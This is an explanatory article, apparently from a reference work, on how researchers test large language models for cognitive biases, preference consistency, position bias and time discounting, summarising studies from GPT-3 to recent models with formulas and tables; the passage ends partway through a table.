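# Cognitive biases, preference inconsistency and time discounting in large language models

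## What a consistent choice is, and how a language model is tested for it

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time. It has learned from a large body of human writing how likely each piece is to follow the words before it, and it picks the next piece according to those probabilities. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. The economists Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that people now also use them to negotiate, to inform lending and to advise households on saving. The models therefore increasingly make choices for people. Since about 2022, researchers have studied those choices with short problems about gambles, estimates and waiting, most of which psychologists and economists first wrote for people.

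Some of these problems have a correct answer, and a systematic error on them is a cognitive bias in the plainest sense. Many do not. Nobody can prove that a safe 500 is better than a gamble on 1,000. What a researcher can check is whether several such answers fit together. Preference consistency is the degree to which they do: whether the choices obey certain rules and could all come from one utility function, an assignment of numbers to outcomes such that the chooser always picks the higher number. ("Prefers", said of a model, means only that it picks one option more often than another.)

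The results are relevant to whether AI systems will pursue distant goals. A system can work towards one outcome for months if its choices stay consistent across wordings, trades and dates. If its choices change with the phrasing of a request, or as a reward comes near, it will tend to drop or undo such a plan.

### The same money in different words

The first rule is that the description of the options should not matter. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published a pair of questions that most people answer in a way that breaks it. In one, the participant has just received 1,000 and must choose between a sure 500 more and an even chance of 1,000 more. In the other, the participant has received 2,000 and must choose between a sure loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000. Adding up what the participant ends with gives this:

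| | Safe option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Given 1,000, then a gain | 1,000 + 500 = 1,500 | 2,000 or 1,000, equally likely |
| Given 2,000, then a loss | 2,000 − 500 = 1,500 | 2,000 or 1,000, equally likely |

Both rows offer the same final sums, so someone who cares only about the final sum can take the 1,500 both times or gamble both times. Most of Kahneman and Tversky's participants took the sure gain but gambled to avoid the sure loss. This is a framing effect, a change of choice caused by describing the same options differently. The human-like answer to this problem is therefore "safe, then gamble".

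Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave twelve language models this pair and fifteen other classic problems, and classed every response as rational, human-like or "other". On this problem they count only "safe both times" as rational. They would class a model that gambled both times as "other", even though it treats the same money in the same way and shows no framing effect. Their "rational" label therefore depends on both consistency and a judgement about how much risk a sensible chooser takes, so a model can score low on such a question without contradicting itself.

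### Preferences that run in a circle

Transitivity is the rule that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Suppose someone who owns A breaks this rule by preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. A trader offers them C in exchange for A and a dollar, and they accept because they prefer C. The trader then offers B for C and a dollar, and finally A for B and a dollar, and they accept both. They now own A again but have lost three dollars. The trader can repeat the cycle, so philosophers call such a person a money pump.

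Circular preferences like these can seem reasonable to the person who holds them. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson opens *Money-Pump Arguments* with a job candidate in 1955 who could be a full professor at $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. One step in rank matters more to the candidate than $500, but $1,000 matters more than two steps. The dean takes a $20 bribe for each change of contract, so after three changes the candidate has paid $60 and is back at the original offer.

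The book acknowledges that a chooser who knew all three offers in advance would probably not make all three trades. Such a chooser can reason backwards from the last offer. They would accept it, so accepting the middle offer leads to A minus the payments. They would rather have C than that, so they stop after the first trade, holding C, which they do prefer to A.

The trader can get around this by rearranging the offers. The trader first offers to end the trading if the chooser pays a dollar to keep A. If the chooser refuses, the trader offers B for A, and accepting also ends the trading. If the chooser refuses again, the trader offers C for A. The chooser would take C at that last stage, so the middle offer is really a choice between B and C, and they would take B. The opening offer is therefore a choice between "A minus a dollar" and B, and anyone who values A over B by more than a dollar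 pays, even though refusing every offer would have left them with A for free. The chooser pays because they look ahead, which is why this version persuades people who dismiss the simple one, and why arguments that capable agents must become consistent often start from losses like these.

One can remove a cycle of preferences on paper by treating "A when B was on offer" and "A when C was on offer" as different options. *Money-Pump Arguments* answers that without some limit on such splitting, no sequence of choices could break any rule. This answer is also relevant to the 1979 gambles, where someone might insist that 1,500 reached through a loss is not the same as 1,500 reached through a gain.

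Buchanan and Foster note that if a language model's choices cycle, the other side of a deal can keep taking money from the person who delegated the decision to the model.

### Waiting for more

Plans also shouldn't change merely because time has passed. Most people value a reward less the longer they must wait for it, and the discount rate measures how fast the value falls with the delay. Researchers mostly use two formulas for this, in which x is the reward, d is the delay and V is what the delayed reward is worth now.

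Exponential discounting: V = x · δ^d, with δ between 0 and 1.

Hyperbolic discounting: V = x / (1 + kd), with k above 0.

Under the exponential rule, each extra day of waiting removes the same fraction of the remaining value. Under the hyperbolic rule, which *Four days later in Cincinnati* credits to the psychologist James Mazur in 1987, that fraction shrinks as the wait gets longer. With k = 0.2 per day, the first day removes about 17% of the remaining value and the thirty-first removes under 3%. The table applies both rules to a choice between 100 on one day and 110 the next. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) use the same amounts in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*.

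| | 100 now | 110 tomorrow | 100 in 30 days | 110 in 31 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.2 | 100 | 91.7 | 14.3 | 15.3 |
| Exponential, δ = 0.95 | 100 | 104.5 | 21.5 | 22.4 |
| Exponential, δ = 0.8 | 100 | 88 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

The hyperbolic chooser takes 100 now over 110 tomorrow, but 110 in 31 days over 100 in 30. If they decide today to wait for the 110, they will change their mind when the 100 is less than five days away. The two rewards are worth the same to them when 100/(1 + 0.2d) = 110/(1 + 0.2(d + 1)), where d is the number of days until the 100, and this solves to d = 5.

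An exponential chooser never does this. The value of the 110 divided by the value of the 100 is 110·δ^(d+1) / (100·δ^d) = 1.1δ, which does not depend on the delay d. A chooser with δ above about 0.91 therefore waits for the 110 whatever the delay, and one with a lower δ always takes the 100.

The chooser with δ = 0.8 values 100 in a month's time at about 12 cents. This is extremely impatient but not inconsistent, because a high discount rate is a taste. The best defence of discounting that Frederick and colleagues know of comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. He argues that a person's hopes, plans and loves change over the years, so their distant future self is partly somebody else, and it cannot be irrational to care somewhat less about that self. A reversal is inconsistent because the chooser makes a plan and later chooses against it, having learned nothing new in between.

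Time inconsistency means preferring the later reward when both are far off and the sooner one when it is near. Experimenters rarely wait to see whether a person's choice changes. Instead, they ask on the same day about today versus tomorrow and day 30 versus day 31, and infer from the answers whether it would. Frederick and colleagues list studies that found this kind of reversal in people and in pigeons. *Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) shows that the two answers can differ without contradiction, because they concern different pairs of dates. They imply that the person would abandon their plan only if preferences are time invariant, meaning that the person will judge "now against a day from now" next month exactly as they do today. Halevy brought students back after four or five weeks and asked again. More than half were time consistent, but only three-quarters of those had given matching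 answers on the first day, as had about half of the inconsistent students.

The inference is safer for language models in one respect. A model that is no longer being trained gives the same spread of answers to the same prompt in March as in April, so time invariance holds more or less by construction. It stops holding once the prompt changes, for instance when a model working through a long task carries notes about what has happened so far.

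### Putting the question to a model

The simplest test is a forced choice. Buchanan and Foster give the model two portfolios to choose between. Portfolio A has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely returns vary) of 10%, and portfolio B has an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. The model must reply with only A or B, so the next piece of text it produces is its choice.

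Behind that letter lies more information than a human subject ever gives away. For every possible next piece of text the model computes a score, called a logit, and the scores fix the odds:

P(A) / P(B) = exp((u_A − u_B) / τ)

Here u_A and u_B are the scores of the two letters, and τ is the temperature, which sets how random the answer is. If A's score is higher by 1, the model picks A 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% of the time at temperature 0.5, and almost always near temperature 0. The difference in scores is the same in all three cases, so comparing percentages from different experiments requires knowing the temperature used in each.

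Buchanan and Foster read the scores directly from open-weight models, whose developers publish the models' internal numbers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish these numbers, so for their models the two economists ask the same question many times and estimate the scores from how often each answer appears. Other studies usually rely on repeated sampling too. Bini and colleagues ask each question 100 times at temperature 0.5 and treat each call as one participant. Because all 100 answers come from a single model, the counts show how strongly that model favors an answer and cannot substitute for the variety of a human sample.

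Testing for many biases requires comparing a model's answers to two prompts. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) write a control and a treatment version of each problem that differ only in the part meant to cause the bias. Anchoring, for example, is the pull of an estimate toward an irrelevant number mentioned beforehand. In one test of it, the model plays a marketing manager at a telecommunications company who must decide what share of the budget to spend on promoting a new service. In the control version, they ask for a share between 0% and 100%. In the treatment version, they first ask whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. A shift toward 87% in the treatment answer is the anchoring effect. They ran 30,000 tests per model, covering 30 biases and 200 such management scenarios, with five variants of each.

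They send the two versions in separate calls, so the model can't adjust one answer to match the other. Bini and colleagues put both halves of the 1979 problem into one call, as the original design requires, and tell the model to treat each scenario as completely separate. A model that reads both at once may notice that the sums are equal. Designs also differ in how much reasoning they allow. Malberg and colleagues let the model reason freely, then use a second prompt to extract its chosen option. Buchanan and Foster ask for one-letter answers, which they compare to fast, intuitive human judgement.

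A low bias score doesn't always mean that a model chooses rationally. The smallest model tested by Malberg and colleagues, Meta's Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored as one of the less biased, but it also failed to pick any option in a third of the cases. Its low score was probably due to a failure to follow the questions rather than to rational choice.

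### Where the option sits on the page

Position bias is a tendency to pick an option because of its place or label in the prompt. It is the main confound in this research because it can be mistaken for a preference. For example, suppose a model always picks the first option listed and is shown the pairs A and B, B and C, and C and A, with the options in each pair listed in that order. It will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, which is a cycle, even though it has no preference among the three.

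Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, measured position bias on MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions. They moved the correct answer to slot A for every question, then to B, C and D, and recorded the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy. For the small model Qwen3-1.7B, the gap was 15 points when it answered directly and 57 points when the prompt also contained five solved examples. The gap for GPT-5.2 was under 4 points when it answered directly.

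Li and colleagues conclude that larger models show less bias, but their results support this mainly for the smallest model. When models answered directly, the gap was 6.6 points for Qwen3-8B and 12.1 for the much larger Qwen3-235B. The gap also varied with language. When asked to think step by step, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese. Their finding that reasoning before answering reduces the bias is more dependable. Adding "Let's think step by step" cut the gap for most models, and DeepSeek-V3.2 showed less bias with its built-in thinking mode on than off. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, warns that neither step-by-step prompting nor telling the model that the order is random eliminates the bias, which is compatible with a reduction.

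Exam questions may also understate the effect of option order, because a model that knows the answer will pick it in any position. *Bits or permutations* (2026), a study of small models, cites a conjecture that order matters when a model is undecided between its top two or three options, and a finding that the bias is detectable only where accuracy is between roughly 60% and 95%. Preference questions have no known answer to keep the choice the same across positions. Buchanan and Foster find that moving an option changes the value a model attaches to it, but that this changes the model's choice only when it is nearly indifferent between the options.

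A made-up example shows why. Suppose being listed first adds 1 to an option's score, and the model samples at temperature 1. If the model otherwise scores X 4 points above Y, it picks X 99% of the time when X comes first and 95% when X comes second, so the order barely matters. If the gap is only 0.2, it picks X 77% of the time when X comes first and 31% when X comes second. An experimenter who tested only one order would then report a clear preference for X or for Y, depending on the order used.

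The standard remedy is to show every pair in both orders and average the results. Malberg and colleagues instead reverse the options in a random half of their tests, which balances the order across many questions. *GYROval* describes a separate dispute over whether models favour a position in the list or the letter "A". Swapping the text while leaving the labels in place cannot settle this, because "A" still always comes first. An experimenter has to move the labels independently of the positions, for example by listing option B above option A. The answer matters little for measuring preferences, as long as each option appears equally often under each label and in each position.

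### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

A base model is trained only to continue text. Given a question about two gambles, it may answer or write another exam question, so experimenters tend to use prompts that stop just before the answer. Instruction tuning further trains the model to follow requests, often using human ratings of its answers. Those ratings are one way human tastes could influence a model's choices. Bini and colleagues suspect that they make newer models more human-like on questions of preference, but did not test this. A reasoning model is trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers.

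Whether more advanced models choose more consistently depends on what "advanced" means, and it can mean at least four things. Scale is the number of parameters. Release date is separate from scale, because a small model from this year may outperform a much larger one from three years ago. General capability is how well a model does across many tasks. The amount of reasoning is how much text a model writes before its final answer, which a user can often change in the settings.

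The effects of size, generation and amount of reasoning are hard to separate in commercial models, since companies rarely publish sizes. Bini and colleagues compare each flagship with a smaller model of the same generation and with its predecessor, but a new generation changes the data, architecture and feedback training all at once. Their cleanest comparison of size is between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, which have similar designs and training data. Malberg and colleagues plot bias against size and, separately, against a capability score from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, and find no clear correlation with either. The best evidence on the amount of reasoning comes from running one model with its thinking mode on and then off, as Li and colleagues did with DeepSeek's, because size, release date and training data then stay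 the same.

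## GPT-3, ChatGPT and instruction-tuned models on the classic problems of psychology

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, as if it were a participant in a psychology experiment. They began with twelve vignettes, short written scenarios from well-known experiments. GPT-3 answered six correctly and made the mistake that people commonly make on the other six, so all twelve answers could have come from a person.

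One of those mistakes was on the Linda problem. The vignette describes Linda as outspoken, bright and concerned with social justice, and the respondent has to judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. GPT-3 chose the second option, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

On another vignette, GPT-3 did better than most people. In a city where 85% of cabs are green and 15% are blue, a witness who is right 80% of the time says that the cab in an accident was blue. The probability that it was blue is 0.15 × 0.8 / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2), or about 0.41, and GPT-3 answered 0.4. When Binz and Schulz instead asked how likely it was that the cab was black, GPT-3 answered 20%, although the vignette mentions only green and blue cabs.

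Other small changes also led GPT-3 to wrong answers. In a well-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but GPT-3 gave the answer most people think of first, 10 cents. It still answered 10 cents when the problem was changed to say that the bat costs $1 more than the bat, which makes no sense. In a logic puzzle about which of four cards to turn over, GPT-3 chose the right two, but it chose wrongly when Binz and Schulz listed the same cards in a different order. These vignettes were probably in GPT-3's training text, so they moved on to four kinds of task that a program can generate afresh.

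### Finding a bias in choice probabilities

One task was choosing between two gambles. On more than 13,000 pairs of gambles, GPT-3 chose better than chance but worse than people, and three smaller versions of it did no better than chance. Binz and Schulz then used 17 problems modelled on those from which Kahneman and Tversky built prospect theory, their account of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities. Each problem offers an option F and an option J. Binz and Schulz recorded the probability that GPT-3 would answer F, balancing the order of the options, and compared two problems at a time with the log-odds ratio:

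L = ln[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − ln[p₂ / (1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of F in the two problems, arranged so that a positive L means a shift in the same direction as in humans.

For example, in the 1979 pair from the previous section, GPT-3 chose the gamble with probability 0.52 when the text described a gain and 0.62 when it described a loss. This gives L = 0.47 − 0.06 = 0.41, a framing effect. An experimenter who recorded only GPT-3's most likely answer would have found no effect, because it favoured the gamble in both versions.

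By this measure GPT-3 showed three of the six biases that Kahneman and Tversky had identified in people. Besides the framing effect, it showed a certainty effect, which is an extra preference for guaranteed outcomes. It also gave more weight to the difference between two small probabilities, such as 1% and 2%, than to the same difference between larger ones, such as 41% and 42%. The evidence for each bias is thin. Two of the pairs in the appendix compare a guaranteed payment with a risky one. In one pair GPT-3 chose the riskier option less often when the alternative was guaranteed (20% against 39%), as people do. In the other pair GPT-3 chose the riskier option slightly more often when the alternative was guaranteed (28% against 22%).

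Later models still show the framing effect, often strongly. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, wrote four scenarios in which 600 people, hectares or other units are at risk. The safe option saves a third of them, and the gamble saves all or none. Each scenario was worded once as a gain and once as a loss. Six models that answered directly, among them GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often under the loss wording. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) describes a 2024 study that fitted prospect theory to GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo and found weaker biases than in GPT-3. But GPT-4o still had a gap of 41 points between the two wordings in Chandramouli and Gernand's scenarios, so a model can have weaker biases by one measure and still change its choice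 with the wording.

The other three tasks tested learning and reasoning. GPT-3 earned more than people when it had to learn from experience which of two options paid better. People explore the less familiar option more when they have more choices left, because they can still use what they learn, but GPT-3's exploration did not depend on how many choices remained. In a two-stage game, its choices reflected which first move usually led to which second stage. It failed the causal reasoning task, giving the same predictions for two different causal structures.

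### Traps that ChatGPT avoided

The bat-and-ball sum comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, wanted more than three items, and items that no model had already read. They produced 150 new problems on the same three patterns:

- Two things cost a given total and differ by a given amount. The cheaper one costs (total − difference) / 2, but the tempting answer is the total minus the difference.
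- Seven people tailor seven jackets in seven hours, and the question is how long four people need for four jackets. The answer is seven hours, but four is tempting.
- A colony of bats doubles daily and fills a cave in 60 days. It half-fills the cave on day 59, but 30 is tempting.

*Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, published in *Nature Computational Science* in 2023, tested OpenAI's models from GPT-1 onwards on 200 items. Fifty of these were semantic illusions, questions that contain a false assumption, such as where on their bodies whales have their gills. They require general knowledge but no arithmetic. The study also gave four items each to 500 people.

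| | Reflection test: correct | Reflection test: tempting answer | Illusions: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 26% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% | 18% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 74% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 88% |

The smallest models rarely gave the tempting answer because they rarely understood the question. GPT-1's answer to the question about the bats, for example, was "a lot". The early models gave the tempting answer in less than 5% of responses, a mid-sized GPT-3 in 21%, and the largest versions in 70% to 90%.

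Most of GPT-3's errors seem to have come from the wording of the problems, not simply from poor arithmetic. In a companion version of the study, *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) removed the wording that sets each trap, such as "more than" in the price problems. GPT-3 then answered 86% to 100% of the items correctly, depending on the pattern. The altered problems are also easier, but the improvement seems too large for that to explain most of it.

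ChatGPT usually wrote out its reasoning, which helps, but this explains little of its improvement over GPT-3. When Hagendorff and colleagues told GPT-3 to use algebra, its tempting but wrong answers fell from 80% to 29%, but its correct answers rose only from 5% to 28%, because much of the algebra was wrong. When they told ChatGPT to give the shortest possible answer without explanation, the GPT-3.5 version did about as well as before, and the GPT-4 version's correct answers fell only from 95% to 88%.

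The researchers could only speculate about the rest, since OpenAI publishes little about its training. Size is an unlikely cause, because OpenAI made GPT-3.5 by training davinci-003 further for chat. ChatGPT may have had more training on human ratings, or it may have been trained on similar puzzles. Two solved examples in the prompt raised GPT-3's score from 2% to 92% on the jacket type, though the price type took about 30 examples to reach 78%. Such training is a weaker explanation for the results on the illusions, which have no common formula.

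### Biases that appear after instruction tuning

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, compared models on three biases before and after instruction tuning. They found that tuning added some human errors, although ChatGPT had seemed to be making fewer of them.

The decoy effect is a shift towards one of two options caused by adding a third that is clearly worse than it. Suppose one phone costs $130 with a quality rating of 40, and another costs $350 with a rating of 60. A decoy might cost $440 with a rating of 50, making it worse than the $350 phone on both price and quality but better than the $130 phone on quality. Someone who picks the $130 phone from the first two and the $350 phone from all three cannot be following one fixed ranking.

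The certainty effect is the tendency to favour an outcome because it is guaranteed. Many people prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, but prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. No utility function u is consistent with both choices if the chooser weights utilities by their probabilities. With u(0) = 0, the first choice means 0.20·u(4,000) > 0.25·u(3,000). Multiplying both sides by four gives 0.80·u(4,000) > u(3,000), which contradicts the second choice. The two choices are therefore inconsistent, even for someone who dislikes risk.

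Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. "All diamonds are gems; some gems are transparent; so some diamonds are transparent" is invalid, because the transparent gems might not include any diamonds. People reject the same argument more readily when it concerns invented things called zint and thade.

For the decoy and certainty effects, Itzhak and colleagues measured how much more often a model chose the favoured option when the bias-inducing feature was present. For belief bias, they measured how much more often it judged an argument correctly when believability agreed with logic than when the argument used invented words. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score indicates a bias in the same direction as the human one.

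| | GPT-3 → davinci-003 | T5 → Flan-T5 | Mistral → Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy favours the dearer option | −0.15 → −0.02 | 0.02 → −0.18 | 0.03 → 0.24 |
| Decoy favours the cheaper option | −0.17 → 0.08 | −0.15 → 0.20 | −0.05 → −0.03 |
| Certainty effect | 0.00 → 0.67 | 0.09 → 0.17 | 0.03 → 0.29 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 → 0.21 | −0.03 → 0.50 | 0.01 → 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 → 0.65 | 0.03 → 0.39 | 0.05 → 0.31 |

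The certainty effect and belief bias rose in all three families, although the rise in T5's certainty effect was not statistically significant. The decoy results were mixed. Flan-T5 nearly always chose the more expensive product even without a decoy, which left little room for a decoy to increase that preference.

The untuned GPT-3's decoy scores reflect position bias, because it picked the last option almost every time. Untuned Mistral's low certainty score depended on the prompt. The score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the level of the tuned version, when Itzhak and colleagues began the prompt with a few unrelated choices, such as one between a white and a black shirt. Other untuned models' scores stayed low, but Mistral's result raises the possibility that tuning brings out a tendency a model already has.

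### Separating the base model from the tuning data

Three of the same researchers, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), tested this directly in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They tuned two base models, OLMo and T5, on each of two datasets: Tulu-2, which consists of dialogues with an assistant, and Flan, which collects more than 1,000 language tasks. They repeated each combination three times with different random seeds (which change details such as the order of the training examples) and scored the resulting models on 32 biases. Models tuned on the same data should have similar biases if the biases come from that data, while models with the same base should have similar biases if they come from pretraining.

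Models with the same base were more alike. Six models that other groups had built on Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same pattern. The average scores for two of the 32 biases show both the pattern and an exception to it:

| | Framing effect | Loss aversion |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo tuned on Tulu-2 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| OLMo tuned on Flan | 0.47 | −0.09 |
| T5 tuned on Tulu-2 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| T5 tuned on Flan | 0.11 | −0.02 |

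The framing scores follow the base model, while the scores for loss aversion (giving losses more weight than equal gains) follow the tuning data.

The result is weaker than the title suggests. On a standard measure of how cleanly items fall into groups, which runs from −1 to 1, grouping by base model scored 0.10 and grouping by tuning data scored 0.03. Both scores are low, though the first is statistically significant. Scores for single biases also vary widely by chance. OLMo's score for status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, was −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 in three runs that differed only in the seed. The less compute-intensive tuning method may also have affected the results, because the original Flan-T5 had a framing score of 0.44, four times that of the researchers' version.

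Research from 2026 supports the view that pretraining and later training affect bias differently. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, studied a simpler kind of bias, in which a model repeats one answer when many would do. Asked for a random popular butterfly, for example, an OLMo model always said "Monarch". The share of 4,442 such questions with a dominant answer was 17.8% after pretraining, 35.8% after instruction tuning and 51.5% after two further training stages. The share with a dominant answer that survived a change of scenario rose only from 9.8% to 12.6%, which suggests that later training mostly added biases that depend on the wording.

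Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, show that comparing a tuned model with its base model can mislead. They added a hint such as "I think the answer is B" to exam questions and counted how often models abandoned a correct answer. In chat format, most base models rarely answered correctly, so they had few correct answers to abandon and looked unbiased. In plain text they often followed the hint, and tuning reduced this in four of six model families. Training one base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none with a hint, made it follow hints in chat format as often as a fully tuned model. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that four of five base models followed hints far less often than their tuned versions. It also finds a weak trace of the tendency inside the base models, which tuning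 amplifies three- to fivefold.

The effects of human ratings are also hard to separate from those of pretraining. Developers often train a separate reward model to predict the ratings and use its scores to tune the chatbot. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) finds that these reward models inherit biases from their own base models.

### Whether the models had read the test

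One objection to all these experiments is that the famous problems, their solutions and the usual human mistakes are widely available online. A model might repeat the usual mistake on the Linda problem because it has read about it, not because it tends to make that kind of error in general. Memorisation of test questions is common. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) flagged signs of it for an average of 72.5% of sampled exam questions across six leading models.

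This objection applies to some of the studies more than others. Binz and Schulz's 13,000 gambles are too many and too obscure for recall to explain much, but their test for prospect-theory biases uses the same style as the published problems and many of the same amounts. Itzhak and colleagues generated hundreds of items from templates, though the prizes in their certainty-effect items are also close to the originals. Hagendorff and colleagues' results on rewritten sums are harder to dismiss as recall. A model that had memorised the solution to the bat-and-ball problem would answer 5 cents, but GPT-3 gave the tempting but wrong answer to new problems with different numbers, which memorising that solution can't explain.

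Solving classic problems with new numbers is only limited evidence that ChatGPT reasons well. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper, points out that a minor variation on a known task might still count as contaminated. A model that has learned the trick behind the bats-in-the-cave problem will also solve versions with different numbers. A stricter test keeps the problem looking familiar but removes the trick, so the remembered answer is wrong.

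Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, tested models and people on 30 riddles and altered versions of them. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, and the solution is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so nothing needs a clever explanation. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 84.9% of the real riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones, while people solved 50.5% and 80.5%. The more fully a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. None of the models used a thinking mode, so the result applies only to direct answers. The result suggests that some of ChatGPT's success on the reflection test could also have come from recognising the type of puzzle.

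### Whether the two findings conflict

The findings that biases vanished in ChatGPT and that tuning adds biases are compatible, because they describe different steps in training. Itzhak and colleagues compared untuned models with tuned ones. Hagendorff and colleagues' striking contrast is between davinci-003, which OpenAI had already tuned on instructions and human ratings, and its successors. Davinci-003 did badly in both studies, with 80% tempting answers in one and a certainty score of 0.67 in the other. Bias could therefore have increased up to davinci-003 and decreased after it.

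The tasks also differ, since the reflection test has correct answers, which further training can teach, while the decoy and certainty effects concern preferences. Itzhak and colleagues' results for GPT-4 fit this distinction only in part. With one example question in the prompt, GPT-4 showed slightly less belief bias on invalid arguments than davinci-003 (0.41 against 0.47) and less than half the certainty effect (0.20 against 0.43). However, its decoy effect for more expensive products was 0.38, while davinci-003 had none. Improvement on the reflection test therefore did not carry over to every kind of choice. Later studies examined this split between belief and preference questions with many more models. Reasoning models may be similarly uneven. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) describes a study in which two of them resisted framing better but showed no comparable gain on other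 biases.

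## Older and newer, smaller and larger models on questions about preferences and beliefs

Bini and colleagues divide their sixteen classic problems into six about preferences, such as whether to take a gamble, and ten about beliefs, such as how likely an event is. They find opposite trends. Newer and larger models gave more correct answers about beliefs, but on preferences they moved towards the answers that most people give, even where those are irrational. The comparison uses three models from each of four companies:

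| Family | Older | Newer, smaller | Newer, larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-4 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 3 Opus |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Meta | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |

These models date from 2022 to 2024, and none is a reasoning model. They also had to give their choice before their explanation, so they could not work through a problem first.

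### Two urns and two hospitals

One preference question comes from a 1961 experiment by the economist Daniel Ellsberg. Urn C holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Urn U holds 100 balls, each red or black, in an unknown proportion. The model chooses an urn to draw from and wins $20 if the ball is red. It then chooses again, this time winning $20 if the ball is black.

Most people choose urn C both times. Let p be the chooser's probability of drawing red from urn U. Preferring C when red wins means p < 0.5, but preferring C when black wins means 1 − p < 0.5, so p > 0.5. No value of p fits both preferences, so Bini and colleagues class "C both times" as human-like but not rational. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B each gave this answer in all 100 attempts.

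The result is weaker evidence of inconsistency than it looks. Someone who thinks that red and black are equally likely in urn U has no reason to prefer either urn, and the question doesn't let them say so. They can break the tie by choosing the known urn, C, both times without contradicting themselves. The prompt also lists urn C first both times, so a model biased towards the first option would give the human-like answer too. A better test would vary the order and raise the prize for urn U to $21. Anyone with a single value of p would then switch to U for at least one of the colours.

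Belief questions are easier to score because they have a correct answer. In one, about 45 babies are born each day in a large hospital and about 15 in a small one. The model must say which hospital had more days in a year when over 60% of the babies were boys. The share of boys varies more in small samples, so the answer is the small hospital. With exactly 15 births a day, the chance of at least 10 boys is 15.1%, or about 55 days a year. With 45 births, the chance of at least 28 boys is 6.8%, or about 25 days a year.

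The human-like answer is that the two hospitals recorded about the same number of days. Choosing the large hospital is neither rational nor human-like, so it counts as "other". GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro were right every time. Llama 3 70B was right 88 times out of 100, and its remaining 12 answers counted as "other".

### How the answers changed with generation and size

Bini and colleagues count the questions on which more than half of a model's answers fall into one class, such as human-like or rational. Claude 2 was mostly human-like on one of the six preference questions, Claude 3 Haiku on three and Claude 3 Opus on four. Haiku was mostly rational on three preference questions, and Opus on none. On the ten belief questions, Gemini 1.0 Pro was mostly rational on two, Gemini 1.5 Flash on five and Gemini 1.5 Pro on all ten.

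They also estimated the average change across all four families. The table gives it in percentage points:

| | From older to newer | From smaller to larger |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences: rational answers | −23 | −33 |
| Preferences: human-like answers | +27 | +22 |
| Beliefs: rational answers | +41 | +24 |
| Beliefs: human-like answers | −33 | −16 |

All of these changes were statistically significant except the rise in human-like preferences with model size. Compared with OpenAI's models, Gemini models were 23 percentage points less likely to answer questions about preferences rationally, and Llama models were 25 points less likely to answer questions about beliefs rationally.

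The trend for preferences is an average over six quite different questions. For the largest model in each family, these were the percentages of human-like answers:

| | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same money as gain or loss | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Even bet: win $110 or lose $100 | 0 | 66 | 88 | 0 |
| Very small probabilities | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
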